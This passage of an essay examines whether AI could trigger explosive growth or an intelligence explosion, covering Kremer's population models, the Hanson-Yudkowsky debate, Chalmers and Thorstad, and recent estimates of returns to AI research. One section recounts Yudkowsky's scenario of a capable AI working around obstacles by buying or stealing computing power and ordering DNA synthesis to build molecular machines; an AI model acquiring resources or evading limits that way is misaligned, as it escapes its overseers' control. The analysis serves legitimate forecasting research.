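The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, but nearly all of that variation is in the last two centuries. The pattern is hard to see in antiquity, when growth fell from 0.14 percent a year after 1000 BC to zero after AD 200, although the population had almost quadrupled. Kremer relies instead on long averages, which do rise, from less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037 percent from then to the year 1 and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600.

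The early figures are also very uncertain. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six datasets it considered, including McEvedy and Jones's, as "educated guess-work". For 4000 BC, Kremer's appendix lists McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 7 million people and the ecologist Edward Deevey's estimate of 86.5 million. Population growth sped up after that date in McEvedy and Jones's figures but fell to less than a sixth of its earlier rate in Deevey's.

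Kremer has two good replies. First, random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it, because a population estimate that is too low makes the next period's growth look too high. Second, if McEvedy and Jones had a theory in mind, it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which is not his theory. He also gets similar results from three other datasets, but this is weaker support than it seems, since the datasets differ little for the recent centuries, which affect the fit most.

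### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares separated regions and doesn't depend on growth rates. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, when ships reconnected the Old World and the Americas.

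| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 | |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the probability of the four inhabited regions falling in this order by chance is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

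The theory predicts the order of the regions better than the size of the differences between them. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas, and it matches the Old World only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in Kremer's world data. Kremer points out that different assumptions about early population narrow both gaps. A harder problem is that larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. This could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

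### Infinity on a Friday

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that population would become infinite on November 13, 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* recounts that they fitted a simple feedback equation to 24 population estimates for the years 0 to 1958 and extended the curve into the future.

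Their formula is roughly 179 billion people divided by the number of years left until the predicted date. This gives 2.7 billion for 1960 and 4.9 billion for 1990, when the actual population was 5.3 billion. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a comment in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For 2019 the formula gives 23 billion, about three times the actual population. In October 2026, Li and colleagues noted that the date was a month away and that world population was still finite.

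*End of the world in 2026?* dates the break with the curve to around 2000 and suggests that the equation failed because it left out finite resources. It finds that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. Von Foerster's margin of error, five and a half years, therefore greatly understated how much the date depended on the exact shape of the curve.

Kremer has a better explanation for the failure than scarcity. Population growth slowed while people were getting richer, because richer families had fewer children.

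### The demographic transition

Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition, and in Kremer's model the acceleration itself causes it. With a land share of one third, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per head constant. When technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, that takes population growth of 0.3 percent. When it improves by 1 percent, population would have to grow by 3 percent a year, but the highest rate in Kremer's table is 2 percent, so faster progress now raises incomes.

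At low incomes, extra income leads to more surviving children. At higher incomes, parents' time, especially mothers', becomes more valuable, and families spend more on educating each child. Population growth then slows even though output keeps rising, and labour becomes a fixed input because extra output no longer produces extra people.

Davidson dates this break to about 1880 in the richest countries. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), an essay on the same feedback loop, dates it to 1960. The dates differ because world population growth kept rising until the 1960s, long after families in the leading economies had become smaller.

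According to Davidson, growth should have stopped accelerating soon after the loop broke, and it did. He argues that AI that could replace people in production and research would restore the link from output to workers, so by default we should expect growth to accelerate again.

Davidson also considers what the long record would suggest without any theory. Growth of world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A naive extrapolation puts growth of 30 percent a year only a few decades away. He gives this trend some weight over long periods, but for the near future he gives more weight to the steady growth of the last 150 years, because the data are newer and better.

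However, today's estimates of how hard ideas are to find fit this history badly. They put r at about one third. If land's share was also one third, population would have grown exponentially, at a rate that never rose. Kremer fits his model to ancient and modern data and gets λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r = 2. Either ideas used to be much easier to find, or land mattered less than he assumed, or something besides the number of people sped up growth. This makes the past acceleration weaker evidence about r today. The mismatch matters less for Davidson's conclusion, because an r of one third would probably still be enough to support it if AI could do all human work.

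### A century and a half of 2 percent

Income per head in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the chemical industry and computers arrived in that time, but growth did not lastingly accelerate after any of them. When researchers asked growth experts for forecasts to 2100, each thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per head would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. Davidson, who reports the survey, doesn't give it much weight because the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 and saw growth figures only for the twentieth century.

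Steady growth is hard to explain. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If population growth ultimately determines growth in income per head, income growth should have slowed sharply. If temporary gains in education and research staffing offset that decline, as Jones argues, the steady 2 percent growth rate is a coincidence of several trends and a poor guide to future growth, which could be faster or slower.

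In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated what this record implies for AI that can do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, sustained for a decade. At 20 percent a year, the economy would grow about as much in ten years as it did in the previous ninety. Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65 percent once such AI exists, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

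Besiroglu sees accelerating growth as something of a historical norm, since growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. He argues that electricity and computers were different because they replaced people in only some tasks, and the supply of workers still depended on human reproduction.

Clancy grants that growth has accelerated before, but points out that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. He thinks AI would continue the automation of the last century, which went along with steady growth. He applies the model by Aghion and colleagues to research and shows that progress stays constant if machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year while each task needs 1 percent more hours a year as ideas get harder to find.

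The historical record can't be used to choose between the two models, because both predict steady growth for a century in which machines took over tasks one at a time. Clancy and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would require either much faster automation or complete automation, but they disagree about how likely that is. Besiroglu says earlier automation depended on engineers redesigning one process after another, whereas AI developers can automate many tasks at once by adding computing power. He expects that going from automating a fifth of tasks to automating nine tenths will take no more than a few decades.

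Clancy replies that companies have always had a reason to automate whatever was holding them back, and that rising research spending has not raised growth. He adds that the computing used for AI grew 100-million-fold in ten years with no visible effect. He took this figure from Besiroglu, who also says that computing doubled every six months, which would be only a millionfold increase over ten years. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow and diseases to progress, new drugs need approval, many professions require a licence, and audiences want to see live performers. He thinks these could together prevent an explosion, though none would alone.

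Besiroglu answers that some waiting is avoidable. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy fairly calls this speculative, but his own claim that the bottlenecks will add up is speculative too. Besiroglu's closing argument is more modest than his opening forecast. He says only that a probability between 25 and 75 percent strikes a balance. The two proposed to meet again once income per head has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

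### Separate growth modes or one curve

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the long acceleration is one smooth curve. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a few periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. This version's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004.

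Some of that better fit comes from having more numbers to adjust, eight against two or three for a hyperbola. Hanson's other version, with four modes, fits almost as well but implies a very different future. If the next mode is faster by the same factor as one of the earlier ones, output would double every one to two weeks in the first version, and anywhere from every few weeks to every four years in the second. In a later abstract, Hanson suggests days, though he considers the evidence weak. Growth in the industrial mode has also been slower than his preferred version implies. That version has output doubling every 6.3 years, or growing more than 11 percent a year, but in Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

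Roodman's own model is closer to the hyperbola. The growth rate of world output depends on the level of output raised to a power B, with random shocks added:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

The term δ represents steady influences such as wear. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the first term, which drives the acceleration, by 46 percent. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a long review of this hypothesis, describes the growth rate as proportional to output, which would make B equal to 1. Even with B at 0.55, Roodman's model makes infinite output practically certain, with a median date of 2047.

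Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. It could grow much faster, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if it destroys something it depends on. The model's median growth forecast for 2020 was about 7 percent, almost twice the average since 2000, so it had already failed to predict the slowdown. Most past observations also lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, where only a fifth should be. History, or at least our estimates of it, has been smoother than the model predicts, and educated guesses in the data could easily make it look smoother than it was.

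In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his less technical account for Coefficient Giving, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and says it is impossible to be sure whether the current one will.

### What a few transitions can establish

These studies provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Hanson's output figures come from DeLong (1998), who had little more than population estimates for most of history. As Hanson (2000) explains, DeLong estimated income per head from population growth, using a relation that seemed to hold between about 1850 and 1950. DeLong's population estimates back to 10,000 BC are the ones Kremer used. Fitting this series more closely cannot correct errors in the atlas it is based on.

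There are also very few transitions to learn from. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, which suggests a chance of about 2 percent per century. We could also count by economic growth instead of years. Hanson's preferred version has two transitions in about 26 doublings of output. At the recent pace of about five doublings a century, the chance of another transition in the next hundred years would be about one in three. We can't determine from the data which way of counting is right.

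Malthus's economy shows that a variable labour supply need not cause runaway growth, and the accelerations show that a steady growth rate can change. The demographic transition is the most useful case for Davidson's argument, because growth stopped accelerating at about the time his theory predicts. But it is only one case, and other things changed too. Kremer suspects that research became more productive around 1800, for social or technological reasons that his model doesn't include.

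The past is least informative about how fast growth could be. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that an economy could double much faster than every 10 to 20 years only if fertility changed radically, but that machines that can replace human labour might remove this limit. Even at its fastest, the human population took about 35 years to double, and each new worker needed many years to grow up.

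## The argument from producible intelligence to an intelligence explosion

The models in the last few sections are mostly about the number of artificial researchers, while an older argument is about how capable each one is. If machines can do research, and research makes machines more capable, each generation should build a better one, and machines should end up far more intelligent than humans.

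The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the classic version in an article usually dated to 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In the terms of growth theory, the argument runs:

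1. Human intelligence has been a fixed input to research.
2. Machines make intelligence producible.
3. Research then improves the machines.
4. Therefore, machine capability runs away.

Good applies the word "unquestionably" to the last line of the argument, that there would be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues quote the same sentence and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something else holds back the feedback loop.

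Human intelligence has not been an entirely fixed input, since American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. But the design of the brain stayed fixed, and in rich countries higher output no longer leads to more people. Producing intelligence is also different from improving it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, gives the example of computers that emulate human brains. Firms could run as many emulations as they could pay for, but beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent. Improving intelligence would require a different method, which Chalmers expects emulated researchers to help find.

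### Tools that improve tools

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and comments. Hanson began by pointing out that this kind of feedback is ordinary. Companies that make tools also use tools, so one tool may help improve a second, which helps improve a third, which helps improve the first. These bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

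Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could become a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that used its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have changed this, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users. He asks why a small group of AI minds should achieve runaway progress if Engelbart's team could not.

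Yudkowsky replied that the two cases differ in what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its work or changes its structure. He thought recursivity and the way early successes make later ones easier explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and saw no reason why AIs should build on their successes better than human teams with tools.

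In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that farming, science and computers all brought compound returns, but the brain stayed constant because people could never use those returns to get larger brains, faster neurons or better algorithms for the neurons to run. An AI could improve its own equivalents of brain size, neuron speed and algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its growth curve to be much steeper than ours.

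He is right that a new feedback loop makes growth steeper, but growth may still slow down. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, letting technology supply its own researchers raises the feedback exponent by exactly 1. With the β of 3.1 from the journal version of Bloom and colleagues' study, the exponent for the whole economy's technology rises from −2.1 to −1.1, so growth still slows. For chips it rises from 0.8 to 1.8, far above the threshold of 1, so growth explodes. The outcomes differ because ideas get harder to find faster in the economy as a whole than in chips.

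Hanson grants in *Foom Debate, Again*, a later summary of the dispute, that AI able to redesign minds would be a new factor in growth. But he says that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, and that only the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates suddenly, greatly and lastingly. He therefore considers another new factor unlikely to do the same, unless there is a specific reason to expect it.

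If "dozens" means sixty, three successes give a starting probability of 5 percent. But that figure depends on what counts as a factor, and Yudkowsky would put AI in the same class as the human brain, not the computer mouse. Hanson wants such judgments to rest on the economics of growth, which does offer a specific reason to set AI apart. With AI researchers, more output would again lead to more researchers, as it did before the demographic transition. Hanson's objection about small teams is also weaker against AI that runs in millions of copies, although copies of one system may tend to have the same ideas.

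### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper restates the issue as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. If a mind uses its thinking to make larger, faster or better-designed minds, how much additional thinking does that produce?

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to more than one neutron in the next round, the reaction sustains itself. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi raised this number to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi could control the reaction because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without the late neutrons, the same return of 1.0006 per round would have doubled the level every tenth of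 a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

Yudkowsky then sketches three possible futures. In one, returns are well below 1 and improvement fizzles out. For example, if improvement grows only as the base-10 logarithm of the work put into it, a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 raises the total only to 6.000003. In this future, engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it isn't worth its cost, because the easy discoveries are gone and millions of von Neumanns achieve little more than one.

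If returns are slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and the economy contributes more to AI than any single AI system contributes to itself. Yudkowsky calls this combustion. If returns are far above 1 and the AI can reinvest them without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an explosion.

His evidence for strong returns is partly evolutionary. Evolving modern humans from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as evolving *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*. He admits that this is heavily simplified, but it is some evidence that better minds did not become dramatically harder to find, at least up to the human level. Natural selection did not itself improve as brains did, however, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about minds that design minds.

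The argument from producible intelligence therefore needs at least four more premises:

- Each improvement helps the next one enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas.
- No essential input stays fixed.
- The time between improvements can keep shrinking.
- The process lasts long enough to matter.

### Whether each gain pays for the next

Chalmers fills in Good's missing step by induction. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is a better designer than they are, so it can build a machine better than any they could build, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. He thinks this process ends in superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He suggests defining the threshold as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred.

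But a series of ever better machines may never get far beyond human intelligence. If the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the second 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and the gain keeps halving, intelligence will never rise more than about 21 percent above the human level.

Chalmers therefore adds the assumption that a system's skill at designing other intelligent systems always rises in proportion to its own intelligence. He calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In 2012 he replied to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

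The next table shows how much depends on it. The first generation gains 10 percent in every row.

| Each gain compared with the one before | Generations to a hundredfold rise | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% larger | 26 | no limit |
| The same | 49 | no limit |
| 1% smaller | 65 | about 17,000 times the start |
| 5% smaller | never | 7 times the start |
| Half as large | never | 1.21 times the start |

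To reach a hundredfold rise, each gain has to be at least about 98 percent as large as the one before. That is demanding, but it is weaker than strict proportionality. Chalmers himself says that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system and for a limited number of steps. It also leaves out time. With equal gains, 49 generations take half a century at one year each and four years at one month each. (For software on a fixed stock of chips, the condition that takes time into account is r above 1.)

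Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says that Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up, so it cannot show that returns stay high. It also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections succeed, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

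Thorstad's case against strong returns starts from the familiar point that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. Better anglers may catch more, but the remaining fish are harder to catch. The analogy supports a positive β, which the growth models already assume. Whether researchers can increase in number and skill fast enough to compensate depends on the size of β.

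A model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad criticises, shows how much the size matters. In this model, the growth of intelligence equals design effort divided by the difficulty of adding one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumes that effort is proportional to intelligence, I, and that difficulty falls as 1/I:

dI/dt ∝ I / (1/I) = I²

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. Bostrom bases the falling difficulty on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, which he assumes took roughly constant effort to sustain. Thorstad replies that chip research had to grow 18-fold.

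His correction is right but barely changes the result, because Bostrom measures the difficulty of adding one more unit of intelligence, not of doubling it again. With the β of 0.2 for chips, this difficulty still falls as I^(−0.8), so the exponent is 1.8 instead of 2, which is far above 1.

Thorstad's more damaging objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to the number of transistors. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He reports that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow even exponentially.

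However, this evidence depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a fixed gap between two players corresponds to fixed odds that the stronger one wins, so a steady rise in a player's rating repeatedly multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent. Better software can also make up for weak returns to hardware, and Yudkowsky notes that chess programs had recently improved much faster than the machines that run them. Chalmers concedes that his own argument also depends on the scale and would fail if we measured intelligence on a logarithmic one. No test score can settle this, so the useful measure is how much sooner better researchers produce the next improvement.

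### Fixed inputs, slow cycles and early endings

Strong returns to intelligence can't sustain an intelligence explosion if some other essential input stays scarce. Thorstad correctly concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt one, but in his example, where one tenth of a computation cannot be sped up, the whole computation can still become up to ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgment, chips for experiments, chips for training and good data as possible bottlenecks in AI research. At least one of these will probably hold back progress eventually, so the most important question is how far AI advances before then.

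Cycle times are easier to quantify. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. As Chalmers explains, infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years. If each generation must take at least a month, a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes about seven and a half years. If every generation takes two years, the same rise takes 98 years. A minimum cycle time of a month therefore delays superintelligence only a little, but a minimum of two years delays it greatly. Thorstad expects mines, chip factories and power plants to keep many cycles long.

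An intelligence explosion also requires rapid growth to last, and Thorstad cites the slowdown in world population growth as a warning that it may not. But an acceleration can have very large effects before it ends. On the estimates that Kremer used, world population rose more than 400-fold between 4000 BC and 1960.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, decide not to build more capable successors. War or scarce resources could also stop the process. The self-improving ability might also be too narrow. For example, programming ability might explode without comparable progress in science or wisdom. He thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because a very good designer of minds could design one that is good at science.

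### Whether intelligence is a different kind of input

The strongest reply to all this is that intelligence, unlike machines or land, can find ways around shortages. Yudkowsky observes that when Fermi's team put a neutron-absorbing rod into their reactor, the uranium bricks did not try to push it out. A capable agent, by contrast, would look for a way around any obstacle. It might buy computing power wherever it is cheapest, steal it, or make better use of what it has.

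In his most dramatic scenario, the AI avoids chip factories. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines that make faster processors. Similarly, Chalmers expects very intelligent systems to find new sources of energy.

This makes it more likely that no essential input will stay fixed. But people have also always tried to get around whatever held them back, and economists measured β and σ in an economy where they were doing so. A more intelligent agent would do it better, but how much better again depends on returns.

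Suppose thinking accounts for two thirds of AI research and experiments for one third, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. With a fixed number of experiments, even unlimited thinking can only triple the amount of research. If better researchers learn to get the same results from half as many experiments, the limit doubles to six times the original amount. To keep research growing, they have to keep halving the number of experiments needed for a given result. Intelligence can therefore raise the limit, but runaway growth requires it to keep doing so fast enough, and each further saving may be harder to find.

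More intelligence may also fail to shorten some delays. Even in Yudkowsky's scenario, the fastest laboratories take up to 72 hours to return an order. That is far less time than it takes to build a chip factory, but the AI cannot reduce it by thinking harder unless it finds another way to make the proteins.

The other part of the reply is that one brilliant mind can do things that many ordinary minds cannot. A thousand average people in 1936 would probably not have produced Turing's work between them. In the usual models of AI efficiency, progress only supplies more researchers of the same ability, so Ord calls them models of a labour explosion. He suggests they may give a lower bound, since AI companies could also put research into making each system more intelligent, and presumably would where that was worthwhile.

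Higher ability can make up for weak returns. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, software progress slows because λ is 0.2 less than β. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency also makes the researchers more able, so that the same number of them produce more ideas in the same time. Progress then accelerates if the increase per doubling exceeds about 15 percent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

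That is not an implausible amount, but it has to come with every doubling. Making minds more able is a research problem too, and it could also get harder. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, the machines are as able as von Neumann and still achieve little. Greater ability therefore makes sufficiently strong returns more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them or ensure that people will let the process continue.

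### Fast growth without an explosion

Growth can be extremely fast without continuing to accelerate. The premises missing from the argument are conditions for continued acceleration, so the fact that an explosion does not follow from producible intelligence does not show that progress will be slow.

Thorstad argues that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. In his example, machine intelligence doubles every two years and so takes twenty years to rise a thousandfold. One could accept all his objections to accelerating growth and still expect that thousandfold rise in two decades. He also says that weaker claims about the economy, though contentious, deserve serious consideration.

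Hanson is another example. He rejects the idea that a single, initially weak AI could improve itself enough over a weekend to take over the world. But according to Yudkowsky, Hanson has also predicted that machine intelligence will make the world economy double every month to every year. By comparison, income per head takes about 35 years to double at today's typical growth rate of 2 percent. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether a single project would pull far ahead of everyone else, which is a separate question from how fast the whole economy would grow.

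Differing definitions of "explosion" add to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, while Chalmers requires only a large multiple of human intelligence within decades. Evidence that rules out the first may not rule out the second.

Thorstad also argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. That is a fair demand on anyone who predicts such growth. But a prediction that AI progress will soon slow down needs evidence too, because we can know that ideas get harder to find without knowing when the difficulty becomes decisive. Thorstad allows that the difficulty may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. In the table above, machines whose gains shrink by 1 percent every generation still become a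 hundred times as intelligent as their first makers, taking only sixteen generations more than machines whose gains never shrink.

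## How strong the feedback in AI research is by current measurements

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to measure the returns that Yudkowsky and Thorstad argued about. They want to know whether AI research could sustain a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. If AI systems did all the research and nothing else held it back, an explosion would occur whenever r, the returns to research, was above 1.

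### Returns to research on AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for three fields of AI. They measure progress by how much less compute (the calculations that chips perform) newer software needs to reach the same performance, and they measure research effort by counting papers. The central estimate is 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval starts at 0.73 for computer vision and 1.07 for language models. For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

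Counting a field's papers leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use a way of connecting network layers that draws heavily on work in computer vision. If the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill also try a measure based on OpenAI's resources since late 2022. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Compute makes up about two thirds of research effort by their estimate. With growth rates in natural logarithms, where 1.1 means a tripling, this gives

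r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

r for language models is either 1.89 or 0.96, depending on whether we measure research effort by papers or by one company's resources. Computer chess has much better records of progress, because ratings track the strength of programs year by year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for chess, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12.

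### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the estimates based on papers to work out how fast progress could become. They include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy.

Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With fully automated research, each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, and nine doublings take

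4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth takes about five weeks.

The 17-month figure depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic and hope only that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β alone. But the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. With a λ of 0.6 and the same ratio, a tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. Software efficiency would also have to improve nearly a millionfold along the way, instead of about 360-fold, so progress would be much more likely to reach a ceiling first.

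However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in the workforce when research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a day of research work. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than current ones, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The larger workforce could make the first doubling take much less than 4.5 months, unless something other than researchers is scarce.

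### Compute for experiments

The 17-month figure assumes that researchers always have enough chips to test their ideas. If researchers and compute instead combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of two thirds for compute, then adding researchers without adding chips contributes only a third as much. Ho and Whitfill note that this puts all their estimates of r below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. This reduction would not apply if better software also let the same chips run proportionally more experiments.

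In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate how well researchers can make up for scarce compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies shifted strongly towards it, which gives an estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58. If that is right, a fixed stock of chips would not by itself prevent an explosion, but an explosion would still require r above 1.

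The result reverses if research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, so the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace large experiments at all. With σ below 1, explosive growth with a fixed supply of chips would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances (a β below zero), which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

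The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The ratio of a third is also in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent.

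A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a very large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about twelve days. The ceiling formula for weak links gives nearly the same number, 32, if compute makes up half of research effort. With the same σ, the limit is about 8 if compute makes up two thirds. If σ is 0.5 and compute makes up half, the limit is only 2. Progress would stop accelerating in all these cases.

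Experiments need less compute if small tests can predict what works in large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research could improve these extrapolations.

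Past progress is some evidence for Josephson's view. Tadepalli cites an analysis which found that training efficiency rose roughly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, that kind of progress could slow sharply. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found these improvements because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for other kinds.

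An experiment could settle more than another statistical analysis. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues mention the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

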